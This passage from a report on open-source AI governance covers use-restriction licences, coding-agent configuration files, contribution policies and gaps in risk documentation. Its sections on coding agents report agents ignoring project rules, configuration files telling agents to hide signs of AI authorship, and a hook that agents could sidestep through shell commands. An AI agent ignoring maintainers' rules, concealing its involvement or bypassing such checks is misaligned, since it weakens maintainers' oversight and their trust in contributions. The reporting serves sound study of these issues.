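Some people do pass the restrictions on. TheBlokeAI's repackaged model *minotaur-15B-GGML* kept a prompt asking users to accept StarCoder's type of licence and its use restrictions. The *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD*, listed in the ScanCode LicenseDB, is available to volunteers for derivatives of Stable Diffusion. It includes a section of prohibited uses to match the original, and it advises against using the licence for anything else because that section means it isn't a free software licence.

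### Whether restricted models are open source

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, doesn't accept licences that restrict what people use the software for. Jewitt and colleagues point out that OpenRAIL and Llama's licences fail this test. The objection is partly practical. Developers can combine dozens of open-source packages because they know that none of them forbids a particular use. If each model has its own list of forbidden uses, someone has to read them all, and the terms may clash. For example, no single licence could satisfy all the terms that apply to an MIT-licensed application containing an OpenRAIL model trained on non-commercial data.

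Supporters such as the RAIL Initiative use "open" in a different sense, to mean free access and flexible reuse subject to the licence's restrictions. The Initiative chose the name "OpenRAIL" partly to distinguish these licences from research-only ones, such as those for Meta's OPT and SEER models. OpenRAIL gives most users more freedom than a research-only licence or no release at all.

This part of the dispute is mainly about what "open source" means, and the open-source side has the better case, because the term has long had a settled meaning for software that developers rely on. But a licence that doesn't meet the definition can still be worth having. Soon after Stable Diffusion came out, an article from Sonar, a software company, agreed that RAIL wasn't open source but suggested that it might be "the most important license of the next 3-5 years". That now looks too optimistic, given the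 falling share of restricted models and Google's move to Apache 2.0.

Whether the restrictions do any good is disputed. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), the paper that proposed them, presented licences as a legally enforceable complement to legislation. It argued that licences would let developers act before lawmakers did and tailor the terms to a model's weaknesses, and would help to establish norms. The RAIL Initiative claims that the restrictions deter misuse even if nobody enforces them, because "there is always an enforcement potential", though it concedes that their presence alone may not be enough.

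Use restrictions could plausibly deter some users. A pharmacy chain with a legal department might well avoid a model whose licence forbids medical advice, but a scammer who already risks prison has little reason to care about a licence. If so, these clauses, like safety filters, would be more effective against accidents, such as a hospital using a model unfit for diagnosis, than against deliberate misuse. No study appears to have measured their effect on users' behaviour.

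Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that US courts would enforce many of these terms. A licence permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid. A court might treat model weights as purely functional and therefore outside copyright, which would leave the publisher with nothing to license.

The publisher could instead argue that the user broke a contract. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so it wouldn't cover someone who got the weights from a third party. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying something that copyright doesn't protect.

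If weights have no copyright, the duties in behavioural-use licences, Apache 2.0 and copyleft licences are all hard to enforce against someone who copies only the weights. The possible lack of copyright therefore gives publishers little reason to prefer Apache 2.0, except that they would lose less if its terms turned out to be void.

Henderson and Lemley think it may be better if courts don't enforce many of these terms, since companies can use them to block competitors and discourage good-faith research. They would prefer laws that forbid harmful uses directly, though they admit that publishers would then have even fewer tools against misuse. They also warn policymakers not to take the terms at face value. When a US agency asked in 2024 about the effects of open models on rights and safety, Meta cited Llama 2's ban on certain high-risk uses in its reply. Lawmakers have relied on licence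 terms too, as in California's rules on revoking licences.

### No known lawsuit by a publisher

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator that had sought damages or a court order for a breach of its use restrictions. At most, companies had suspended accounts on their platforms. Stable Diffusion seemed an ideal test case because people had widely used image generators to make sexual images of others without consent, which the usual licence terms would forbid. Yet no publisher had sued those users.

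In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make nonconsensual nude images. The suit was a public action under California's business law, so it shows that authorities can act against misuse without relying on a model's licence.

Nothing suggests that publishers have since gone to court over behavioural-use clauses. The two 2026 papers by Jewitt's group cite lawsuits over training data and ordinary software licences, but none over such a clause. The software cases show that courts can enforce licence conditions. In 2024, for example, a French appeal court awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange for violating a copyleft licence. But that case concerned code, which copyright clearly protects.

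Informal requests have had some success. Wang and colleagues reported 60 licence conflicts to the projects responsible. Developers confirmed 11 and had fixed eight when the paper appeared. Six of the 11 involved AI licences such as Llama 2's. The reports concerned incompatible terms rather than harmful uses, but a volunteer who can't afford a lawyer could send the same kind of message to a project that has dropped their restrictions.

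## Rules for coding agents in repository files

Many projects now have rules for AI coding agents, in addition to the licences and model cards that publishers write for people. About two fifths of the files that configure these agents contain a rule matching a published AI ethics principle. Most of these rules protect the people working on the project, and nearly all are plain-language instructions that an agent can fail to follow.

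### What an agent reads, and when

An agent can follow a project's rules only if they are in its *context*, the text that the underlying model receives. The agent's software therefore loads a *context file*, such as AGENTS.md, into every session. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, its agent Codex reads these files once, before it starts work. It starts with the developer's personal file, then goes through the project's folders from the top down. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, looks for CLAUDE.md and by default uses AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md. It loads a subfolder's file when it opens something in that subfolder.

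Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, identified eight ways to configure an agent through files in a repository. The volunteers behind Leaflet could use them like this:

| Mechanism | When it takes effect | Leaflet's version |
|---|---|---|
| Context file | Every session | "Ask a volunteer before changing the dosing filter." |
| Rule | Every session, or when the agent opens a matching file | "Add a test for every change to the filter." |
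| Skill | When someone calls it or the model finds it relevant | Steps for adding leaflets in a new language |
| Command | When the developer types a shortcut | A prompt to run the 200 questions about children |
| Subagent | When the main agent hands over a task | A reviewer that looks only for dosing errors |
| Settings | Throughout | A ban on commands that upload weights |
| Hook | At a fixed point, such as before each edit | A script that blocks edits to the filter |
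| MCP server | When the agent needs an outside tool or data | A connection to a medicines database |

Most projects that configure an agent rely on a context file. Galster and colleagues found at least one of the eight mechanisms in 2,853 of 32,564 well-established projects (8.8%), and few of those had skills or subagents. The group's search found 4,738 configured repositories in March 2026, and other researchers who repeated it in August found 8,945.

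### Instructions, settings and hooks

The sentence in Leaflet's context file does not prevent the model from editing the dosing filter without asking anyone, because CLAUDE.md is, in Anthropic's words, "context, not enforced configuration". Anthropic recommends keeping each file under 200 lines because models follow longer files less reliably. It also warns that when two instructions conflict, a model may follow either one.

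Settings and hooks don't depend on the model's cooperation. Anthropic explains that Claude Code itself enforces permission rules, whatever the model tries to do. A hook based on Anthropic's example script would protect the dosing filter as follows:

1. The model asks to edit `dosing_filter.py`.
2. Before making the edit, Claude Code runs the script and gives it the file's path.
3. The script finds the path on a list of protected files and returns an error code with a short explanation.
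4. Claude Code cancels the edit and shows the model the explanation.

On the five-step scale, the instruction is a specific provision and the hook is an enforced one. But the hook runs only when the model uses an editing tool, so unless the volunteers add a second hook for shell commands, the agent could still use one to change the file. A contributor who uses a different agent would also need a different hook.

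Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide to Codex, recommends settings for firm limits and AGENTS.md for general guidance. But it warns that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost any file on a computer, even with a setting meant to prevent this.

### Ethics-related rules in 40,079 files

*Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, October 2026) reports how often these files address ethics. Several of the researchers had earlier studied ethics passages in model documents. The study uses 40,079 configuration files from 8,893 GitHub repositories. The sample covers open-source software in general, not just machine learning, and excludes projects with a single contributor.

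The researchers compared the files with Australia's AI Ethics Principles, eight voluntary principles from 2019. They split the files into 229,816 sections and had two open-weight language models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, check each section. A file counted if either model matched any of its sections to a principle.

To test this method, the researchers hand-labelled 962 files that they hadn't used to develop the prompt. Precision was 95% and recall was 96%. Ethics-related files were overrepresented in this test. After adjusting for that, the researchers estimated 85% precision and 89% recall for the full collection. False alarms and misses nearly cancel out, so correcting for them would lower the overall share by only about two percentage points.

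At least one ethics-related statement appeared in 39.4% of files and 61.5% of repositories. For each file type, the table shows the share of files that matched any principle and the share that matched each of the five most common principles.

| File type | Files | Any principle | Accountability | Transparency | Privacy and security | Reliability and safety | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
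| Context files | 20,210 | 37.1% | 17.0% | 14.3% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 6.2% |
| Rules | 1,571 | 33.0% | 11.1% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Skills | 6,783 | 55.8% | 36.3% | 27.1% | 14.3% | 22.2% | 6.6% |
| Commands | 1,877 | 57.1% | 44.5% | 25.5% | 13.6% | 15.3% | 4.7% |
| Subagents | 1,981 | 64.2% | 35.0% | 29.4% | 27.0% | 29.7% | 9.1% |
| Settings | 1,083 | 12.7% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 7.7% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
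| Hooks | 334 | 22.2% | 12.0% | 0.6% | 14.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| MCP servers | 330 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Other | 5,910 | 24.3% | 9.4% | 8.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% | 2.7% |
| All files | 40,079 | 39.4% | 20.6% | 16.0% | 15.1% | 14.4% | 5.6% |

The other three principles were rare. Human-centred values and contestability (people's ability to challenge an AI system's decisions) each appeared in 1.2% of files, and wellbeing in 0.6%.

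Skills, commands and subagents matched more often than context files, probably because they describe particular tasks, such as publishing a release, where asking for approval makes sense. Settings, hooks and MCP files made up only 1.4% of the ethics-related files. The true share may be higher, since a hook can block a dangerous command without containing text that the models would classify as ethics-related.

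### Much of it is ordinary engineering

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they matched rules to principles by content, regardless of why developers wrote them, so some of the rules may just be good engineering practice. For example, one settings file blocks the command `git reset` because it had "caused work loss multiple times". The rule fits the principle of reliability and safety, but the developers may only have wanted to stop losing their work.

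Rules about passwords and access are similar. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey that found security instructions in 14.5% of 2,300 context files and treated them as a software requirement. That share is close to the 16.7% of context files that matched the privacy and security principle.

The share of flagged files also depended heavily on the prompt. At least one model flagged 13% of files when the prompt contained only the definitions of the principles, and 39.4% when it also included examples of how the researchers had settled borderline cases. Adding the examples was reasonable, because the resulting labels agreed much better with the human labels. But the increase suggests that about two thirds of the flagged files have a connection to ethics that neither model identified from the definitions alone. The 39.4% is therefore the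 share of files with a rule that overlaps with an ethics principle, and the share whose developers had ethics in mind is probably much smaller.

### Accountability as approval, fairness as translation

Gao and colleagues also read 702 samples closely, with 68 to 95 files for each principle. Of the 95 accountability files, 60% included instructions for the agent to get a person's approval before acting, for instance before committing or deleting something. In 41%, the agent was to let a person decide when a task was unclear. Only 16% included instructions for anyone to review the agent's output.

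Approving a plan is a weaker check than reviewing the resulting code. A Leaflet volunteer might approve a plan to "simplify the dosing filter" without realising that the new version would no longer recognise "my six-year-old".

Transparency mostly meant explaining changes to other developers (60% of 95 files) and not overstating results (38%). One file requires the agent to describe its output as compiled but not tested. Such rules are useful but do little to inform the people who use the finished software.

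The fairness instructions were mostly about translation and accessibility. Of the 93 files with fairness instructions, 42% covered languages and regions, 32% covered users with disabilities, and 32% made accessibility part of the development process. None contained an instruction about discrimination or bias, although the Australian principle explicitly includes unfair discrimination.

With a sample of 93, the true share of fairness files with such an instruction could still be as high as about 4%. Many of the projects probably make no decisions about people, so the absence would be more worrying among projects that build models for lending or hiring.

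### Agents follow some rules and ignore others

Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents obey the instructions, but Voria and colleagues did so for a smaller set of context files, covering instructions of all kinds. They used a language model to write a checking script for each instruction, then ran each script on code changes that agents had made while the instruction was in force.

Across the 2,053 instructions that could be checked, the average compliance rate was 59.8%. Agents followed 54.4% of these instructions in every relevant change and 37.3% in none. These rates are rough, because a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant change and only 67 of 94 scripts passed a manual check. Some scripts were too strict, for example treating an illustrative file name as a requirement, so a few of the instructions recorded as never followed may be measurement errors. Thin evidence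 doesn't fully explain the split, because agents either always or never followed 86% of the instructions that had at least five relevant changes.

The scripts could check only instructions that leave evidence in the files. The most common accountability rule, an instruction to ask for approval, usually leaves none, so these results show little about it.

### Policies on AI contributions

An *AI contribution policy* is mainly for people. It tells them whether they may use AI in the work they submit, and on what terms. Maintainers have written many of these policies in response to large numbers of low-quality AI-generated submissions, which take volunteers' time to review.

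*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, September 2026) reported that 245 of the 2,000 most popular active GitHub repositories (12.3%) had such a policy. Most of these policies were part of a general guide for contributors. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the researchers considered an agent configuration file only if it contained the word "policy".

They then added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel, for a total of 281:

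| What the policy says | Share of 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI for code | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI for code | 14.9% |
| Requires close human involvement, such as testing and understanding the code | 67.3% |
| Requires people to disclose their use of AI | 48.8% |
| Makes the human contributor responsible | 43.4% |
| Forbids AI for communication, such as comments and discussions | 27.8% |

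Several machine-learning projects set rules for contributions made with AI. PyTorch encourages the use of AI but attaches conditions, and Keras requires contributors to disclose any use of a coding agent. DSPy, a library for building language-model programs, rejects submissions from fully autonomous agents and may ban the accounts that send them.

These policies change quickly. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy in the 10,000 most popular repositories. Maintainers created 84 of these files in 2026 and had already revised 51% of the 92 at least once. Only 31 of the 196 commits clearly explained the change. The most common reasons were stricter quality control (8) and clearer disclosure rules (7). Five commits only made the policy easier to find.

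Some configuration files seem to work against disclosure. Of the 15 transparency files that covered credit for AI, six included instructions for the agent to remove signs of its involvement. Gao and colleagues didn't check whether those projects also require disclosure, so the instructions may not break any policy. Contributors to the Python library Requests, for example, may use AI but are told to remove AI co-author labels and take full responsibility for the code.

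### Agents rarely look for the policy

Coding agents often miss these policies because their software doesn't load most contributor guides automatically. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents 106 tasks from 49 repositories. When the relevant policy was not in a file that loads automatically, the agents opened it in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%).

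None of the agents refused to contribute to a project that banned AI contributions. When the researchers put the ban in AGENTS.md, three agents still never refused, and the fourth refused in three of 30 runs. The agents had conflicting instructions, though, because the task asked them to contribute. A person who reads the ban before starting an agent is in a better position to comply.

In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 12 Python projects, including the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The agents broke 43.1% of the project rules that applied, even when told where to find them. Compliance was lowest for rules on AI contributions, at 15% to 21% depending on the software running the model. Compliance with these rules rose to between 27% and 31% when the agents received a list of all the rules.

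Automatic checks could help with some of these rules. When Yang and colleagues told agents which rule they had broken and let them try again, compliance with testing requirements rose to at least 90% for every agent, and disclosure rose to between 55% and 97%. The agent at 55% often named the wrong company as its maker, an error that a check for a completed disclosure form would not catch.

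## Which projects document risk, and why others do not

About 98% of deployable models on Hugging Face have no completed risk section. Larger teams and publishers who report test results fill it in more often. Developers who leave it out or keep it vague say they can't measure the risks, nobody rewards them for trying, or someone else is responsible. Many do lack the skill or the people, but this can't be the whole explanation, because well-funded companies also publish little about the safety of their AI agents.

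### Publishers who report tests also report risks

Chakraborti and colleagues, who scanned Hugging Face in June 2024, also used logistic regression to study what the few models with risk sections had in common. This method estimates how strongly each factor is linked to an outcome while holding the others constant. One sample was the 7,092 models with public training data and a known size, and the other was the 789 of these that had entered the Open LLM Leaderboard.

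The table shows how the odds of documenting risk differ with each factor, calculated from the paper's coefficients. A number above 1 means higher odds.

| Factor | Larger sample (7,092) | Leaderboard sample (789) |
|---|---|---|
| Card reports an evaluation | × 2.49 | Not tested |
| Card reports a carbon footprint | × 8.8 | × 10.7 |
| Larger team | × 1.21 | × 2.9 |
| Publisher is a company | × 0.81 (unclear) | × 0.19 |
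| Higher leaderboard score | Not tested | × 0.47 |
| Medical training data | × 0.29 (unclear) | × 1.8 (unclear) |

The figures for team size and leaderboard score are for an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much models typically differ. "Unclear" means the result did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.01).

The paper describes models with a reported evaluation as "149.2% more likely" to document risks, but this figure is the increase in the odds, not in the probability. Suppose 6% of models without a reported evaluation document their risks, which means odds of 6 to 94. Multiplying those odds by 2.49 gives about 15 to 94, or a probability of about 14%, which is 2.3 times as high. The odds ratio and the ratio of probabilities are close here only because risk sections are rare. If half of the models without a reported evaluation had a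 risk section, the same odds ratio would raise the share from 50% to 71%.

Evaluation and risk documentation may be linked because testing a model reveals problems, which the publisher then reports. But risk documentation is much more strongly linked to reporting a carbon footprint, and estimating the electricity used in training reveals nothing about bias or wrong answers. Chakraborti and colleagues take the carbon link as a sign of general ethical awareness. A simpler possibility is that some people fill in every section of a form and others fill in none. The link with evaluation remained after the researchers adjusted for carbon reporting, but only about 2% of the models reported a footprint, so this adjustment can't remove most differences in how careful publishers are.

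Together, the factors predicted risk documentation poorly, with an R² of 0.115 (1 would be perfect prediction). Most of what separates publishers who document risks from those who don't is therefore not in the data that Hugging Face records.

### Too few people, or the wrong skills

Lack of time and skill is an obvious explanation for missing risk documentation. Individuals published 87.57% of the 456,545 deployable models, and few of them had help. Chakraborti and colleagues found that 86.34% of these models had never received a pull request, a change proposed by another user.

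The results for team size fit this explanation, as does the finding that publishers with many models document risks less often. In the leaderboard sample, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of models a publisher had released was associated with about half the odds of a risk section. Someone who uploads a new model every few days has little time to write about each one. But a large team may also have more to lose from a scandal, so these results don't prove that time is the reason.

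*Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 people in the United States and the European Union who had documented generative models on Hugging Face or GitHub. Fourteen of them fine-tuned models, and two had worked on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. Three worked only as individuals, and another five combined individual work with a job in industry or academia. The researchers recruited partly by contacting the makers of popular models, and people who agree to discuss documentation probably care about it more than most, so the typical hobbyist is likely to document less than these 17 did.

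Several of the interviewees didn't know how to assess the risks. An academic who had helped to build a foundation model said that people who build models aren't necessarily trained for this and "don't really know where to start." His team tried to provoke bad answers by chatting with the model, but they couldn't say how often it made things up, so their documentation could only include a general warning. By contrast, a developer of a model that handles images and text had help from his organisation's ethics team, which tried to make the model produce offensive content and helped to write the section on bias, risks and limitations. That section was the only part of the model card that the developers hadn't written themselves.

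Developers also tended to measure whatever was easiest. The same developer tested his model for gender, race and age bias with FairFace, an established set of test images, because it was easy to add to his code and let him compare his results with other people's. He didn't report how often the model made false statements, partly because he rarely saw companies use benchmarks for this. Another developer considered bias and toxicity "way too hard" to document because they vary between cultures. Tang and colleagues respond that researchers have measured toxicity and bias across cultures, so this may be less difficult than it seems.

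Earlier research on documentation, mostly inside companies, found that people generally knew what to write but lacked time, incentives or support from managers. Tang and colleagues argue that developers of generative models have the more basic problem of not knowing what can be measured. Developers of a loan model can compare its answer with what the borrower later did, but a storytelling model has no answer to check in this way. The developer of one storytelling model said he left standard benchmarks out of his model card because a maths test is irrelevant to writing stories.

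Lack of skill is a good explanation for missing test results but a weaker one for blank sections, because a publisher who can't measure bias can still say which languages they tested.

### High scores and missing warnings

Some publishers may skip the risk section because they are rewarded for performance. The Open LLM Leaderboard ran from May 2023 to June 2024 and ranked models by their average score on six tests of school science, common sense, academic knowledge, maths and the tendency to repeat popular falsehoods. A high rank brought publicity, but none of the tests measured whether a model worked worse for some groups of people.

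Among the 789 models in the leaderboard sample, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 53% lower odds of documenting risks. For a model with the sample's average chance of having a risk section (8.7%), that would mean a chance of about 4%.

This result is statistically significant but fragile. About 69 of the 789 models (8.7%) documented any risks, and the regression had 24 factors. That is about three such models per factor, while a common rule of thumb is at least ten. A few unusual publishers could therefore strongly affect the estimates. The sample is also a small part of the 7,173 models that completed all six tests, because Chakraborti and colleagues excluded those without public training data.

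The leaderboard doesn't seem to have discouraged people from documenting risks, since models that entered it had risk sections slightly more often than the larger sample they came from (8.7% against 7.9%). The regression also doesn't control for whether a model is a derivative. If many of the best entries were fine-tunes of other people's models, their short model cards might reflect how their makers worked and have little to do with competition.

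The interviews provide better evidence that marketing matters. When Tang and colleagues asked one developer why he hadn't described his model's limitations in detail, he asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses. Another, at a startup that makes small, efficient models, believed that benchmarks for bias and false statements existed, but his company was concentrating on efficiency first because it could market that.

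Developers who do write about risks may get little in return. The academic who had worked on a foundation model never received feedback from the open-source community on his section about bias and limitations. The developer with the ethics team said that people approved of such sections but "don't find it necessary." This fits what Ye and Zhou found when they compared discussions on GitHub and Hugging Face. GitHub users tend to report faults and suggest features, while Hugging Face users are more likely to ask how to use a model or discuss how well it performs.

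Publishers who document risks don't appear to lose many users, though. In the larger sample, models with more likes were slightly more likely to document their risks. This is weak evidence, because the link depended on how the researchers transformed the data.

### Control ends at release

Many developers also believe that someone else is responsible for harm. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees said he did not need to report bias when he fine-tuned an open model on a published dataset, because people already knew what was in the data. He added that others might be testing for particular biases. The startup developer tested his customers' models extensively for the uses they cared about, but for open models he reported standard benchmarks and told users to check the quality themselves.

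Another developer worried that describing appropriate uses might make him liable for misuse. He preferred a licence like MIT's, which disclaims liability, and pointed out that documentation doesn't stop anyone from abusing a model. A fourth developer's team had written a disclaimer and pasted it into every model card.

In the best-known study of this attitude, *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven members of an open-source project that makes deepfake software, including developers, moderators and users. Deepfakes are videos in which one person's face replaces another's. They chose the project as an extreme case. An earlier study they cite found that 96% of online deepfakes were non-consensual pornography, so nobody in the project could reasonably have thought misuse was unlikely.

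The members gave several reasons why they couldn't prevent it:

- *Freedom 0.* This principle of the free software movement gives everyone the right to run a program for any purpose. The project's licence protects that right.
- *Neutral tools.* One member said that if he painted something offensive, "you can't blame the paint manufacturer." Others compared the software to Photoshop.
- *Inevitability.* The original face-swapping code was already in circulation, and people could use a competing program if this one disappeared.
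- *Lost control.* The leaders had considered a filter against pornography and a watermark to identify the videos as fake. They decided against restrictions because anyone could remove them from the code, and because users might move to a modified copy whose community had no ethical rules.

The last argument is the strongest, since people do remove safeguards from open models. But one member disagreed, saying that people who want to make pornography often have little interest in how the software works, so a built-in restriction would stop many of them even if skilled programmers could remove it. Widder and colleagues also point out that the leaders had chosen the licence they said prevented them from acting, although changing it later would have required the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous.

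The project's members did more than these arguments suggest. They published a prominent statement that the software was for ethical uses only, and they banned people who asked for help with pornography and refused them technical support. They did this partly to protect the project's reputation. Google had removed it from search results, and GitHub had put it behind a login page. But one leader, who sometimes saw from crash reports that people were using the software for pornography, ignored this because the reports helped him improve the program.

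The project therefore had a clear warning about misuse, even though many of its members thought that users were responsible for any misuse. Instead of leaving the risk section blank, people who believe this may write a disclaimer, which is an easy way to tell users that they are responsible.

Widder and colleagues distinguish harms caused by faults in a program from harms caused by how people use it. Openness helps with faults, because anyone can inspect the code and find them, but it also makes harmful uses easier. The distinction also matters for model cards. Leaflet's volunteers have some excuse for not predicting that someone would use the chatbot to write convincing fake medical advice, because they can't control how people use it. That doesn't excuse not reporting that the chatbot gives an adult dose in answer to 31 of 200 questions about children, a fault the model had before anyone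 downloaded it.

Other work suggests that this attitude is common well beyond deepfakes. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises later interviews by Widder and Nafus, in which engineers took responsibility only for the parts of a system under their direct control. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, where each organisation can plausibly blame another and few keep the records needed to show who caused a failure.

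But not everyone in open-source AI shares this view. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four researchers and developers who had released projects under responsible-AI licences. The four said they wanted to share their work openly but worried about how people would use it, and they chose to restrict some uses. They had an average of 18 years of experience in AI, so they may not be typical. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where people from universities, companies, government and non-profits disagreed about whether openness should be mandatory or conditional. Freedom 0 is still the norm in open-source software, but it is now disputed for AI.

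### Models too minor to need a warning

A blank risk section can also be reasonable. Some models do nothing that could hurt anyone, and others have no users. Chakraborti and colleagues found that only 5.46% of deployable models were in use in any application on Hugging Face. A student who uploads a model only for a course has little reason to write about its social effects.

Chakraborti and colleagues found that models trained on medical, legal or financial data were no more likely than others to have documented risks. Risk sections should be more common among models for such sensitive fields if publishers left the section blank mainly because their models were harmless. In the larger sample, the odds of having documented risks were 71% lower for medical models, though this difference was not statistically significant. The regression gave no usable estimate for models tagged as unsuitable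 for some audiences, probably because none of them had documented risks.

This is only moderate evidence against the explanation. The researchers identified a model's field from labels on its training data, which may not show how people use the model, and some fields may have had few models. Models with larger training datasets did tend to have more risk documentation. This could be because publishers wrote more about powerful models, or because people with more resources both trained larger models and wrote fuller model cards.

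The developers in Tang and colleagues' study tended to describe risks as well known rather than small. Many of them had popular models, so they were unlikely to say that nobody would be affected. One developer said people already understood that language models are unpredictable. This is a poor reason to leave the section blank, since different models make different mistakes.

Small risks could still account for much of the 98%, since so many models are hardly ever used. None of these studies tested this by taking a random sample of models with blank risk sections and asking independent reviewers how many needed a warning.

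### Large companies leave gaps too

Being a company doesn't seem to make a publisher much more likely to document risks. In the larger sample, Chakraborti and colleagues found no clear difference between companies and other publishers. In the leaderboard sample, companies had 81% lower odds of documenting risks, although this estimate also depends on the 69 documented models. If lack of resources were the main problem, companies should do much better than volunteers. These results are only a partial test of that, because they compare publishers with teams of the same size, which removes one of the main advantages companies have over individuals.

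*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of commercial products, found a similar pattern. It collected public information on 30 widely used AI agents as of 31 December 2025. To qualify, an agent needed heavy public interest, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer prominent in AI safety commitments or similar schemes. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, including risk assessments, test results and known incidents.

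Of the resulting 240 entries, 135 (56%) were empty, compared with at most about 8% of the entries on other subjects, such as price and technical design. Only four of the 30 agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system card, a document on a system's tests and risks. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information on outside testing for 23 agents.

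Staufer and colleagues report 227 empty entries in total out of 1,350, while the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026) gives 198. The gap between safety and other subjects is large with either number. According to Cambridge's announcement, 13 of the agents had the highest levels of autonomy, and developers disclosed safety evaluations of only four of these agents.

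Comparing the Index's rate of four out of 30 (13%) with the 2% rate for models on Hugging Face doesn't show whether companies or volunteers are more open, because the Index covers famous products and the 2% includes abandoned experiments. The Index also excludes information about the underlying models, some of which have long system cards. A developer could argue that those cards document the important risks. Staufer and colleagues disagree, because much of an agent's behaviour depends on its tools, memory and permissions. For example, an agent may be able to delete a customer's files even if the model it is built on only writes text.

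Most of the agents were closed products, and developers had published the framework code for only seven of the 30. One of these seven, Codex, was among the four agents with a system card. These numbers are too small to show whether open or closed agents have better documentation.

Companies also differed greatly. Claude Code had information in all eight safety categories, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had it in only one. Staff and money make thorough documentation possible, and the most consistent reporting came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many other companies that could afford thorough documentation didn't produce it. Staufer and colleagues gave all the developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only four developers sent substantive comments.

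Rewards for performance seem to explain only part of this. Developers reported capability benchmark results for just nine agents and internal safety results for five. Most published neither, at least for the agent itself, although Cambridge quotes Leon Staufer as saying that developers are much more forthcoming about what their agents can do than about safety.

*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found that industry developers ultimately left the main responsibility to their users, even when they were committed to preventing harm. One developer who worked on healthcare AI felt more personally responsible than the others because they saw a direct link between their work and some users' well-being.

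A current example from the Index is HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build their own agents on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will build, and the customers can't inspect the model. HubSpot provides security certificates and had an outside firm test its defences, but it published neither the methods nor the results, and its customers are responsible for most of the safeguards on their own agents. Leaflet's volunteers are in much the same position between the maker of their base model and the pharmacies that use the chatbot, except that they have no budget for an outside test.

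## How templates, platforms and laws change what projects provide

Reminders and drafting tools can get developers to write more about risk, but the experiments so far are small, and none has measured whether harm to users fell. GitHub and Hugging Face leave most documentation to the publisher. Laws require more, and since September 2026 a California law appears to have covered even unpaid hobbyists who publish image generators.

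### A reminder next to the code

Many developers build models in a notebook and write the model card later in a separate file. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) presents DocML, a free add-on meant to let developers do both in one place. It displays the nine sections of the original model card proposal in a panel beside the code. When the developer points at a heading, DocML shows what belongs there, and it links to good examples. It lists any empty sections before exporting the card. It also connects sections to the code they describe, so that someone who changes how the data is cleaned can find the paragraph to update.

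The researchers tested DocML on 16 people who had shared a model before, and randomly gave the tool to eight of them. Everyone received a notebook and a poor model card. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and complete the card, and another 20 to build a new model and update the card.

Three of the eight people with DocML wrote something about ethics, such as that the model used race and ethnicity as inputs, and none of the other eight did. This is encouraging but weak evidence that DocML prompts people to write about ethics. If three of the 16 would have done so anyway, all three would have been in the DocML group by chance about one time in ten. Because of a technical fault, one of the three also got access to DocML only at the end of the second task.

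DocML did not help people find errors. Each card contradicted its notebook in three places, so each group had 24 errors to find. The group with DocML fixed nine and the group without it fixed ten.

The tool requires little from a maintainer beyond time to write. Getting people to install it is harder. Bhat and colleagues note that developers on GitHub had barely used an earlier program, the Model Card Toolkit, which copies test statistics from code into a model card. They suggest this was because it gave little help with the sections on intended uses and ethics, which someone has to write by hand.

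### Forty minutes per card, and perhaps more downloads

Publishers might write better cards if they knew that users would notice. In November 2022, Liang and colleagues tested whether users notice by adding detailed cards to 42 fairly popular Hugging Face models whose existing cards had at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote the new cards, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each.

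The researchers added the cards in two batches, a week apart, and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They also tracked 92 similar models that got no new card, so they could subtract any change that affected the whole site.

| | Models given a card | Change in their downloads | Change in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 26 | +2.2% (95% interval: −1.5% to 5.9%) | +2.4% |
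| Second batch | 16 | +29.0% (95% interval: 10.6% to 47.5%) | No clear change |

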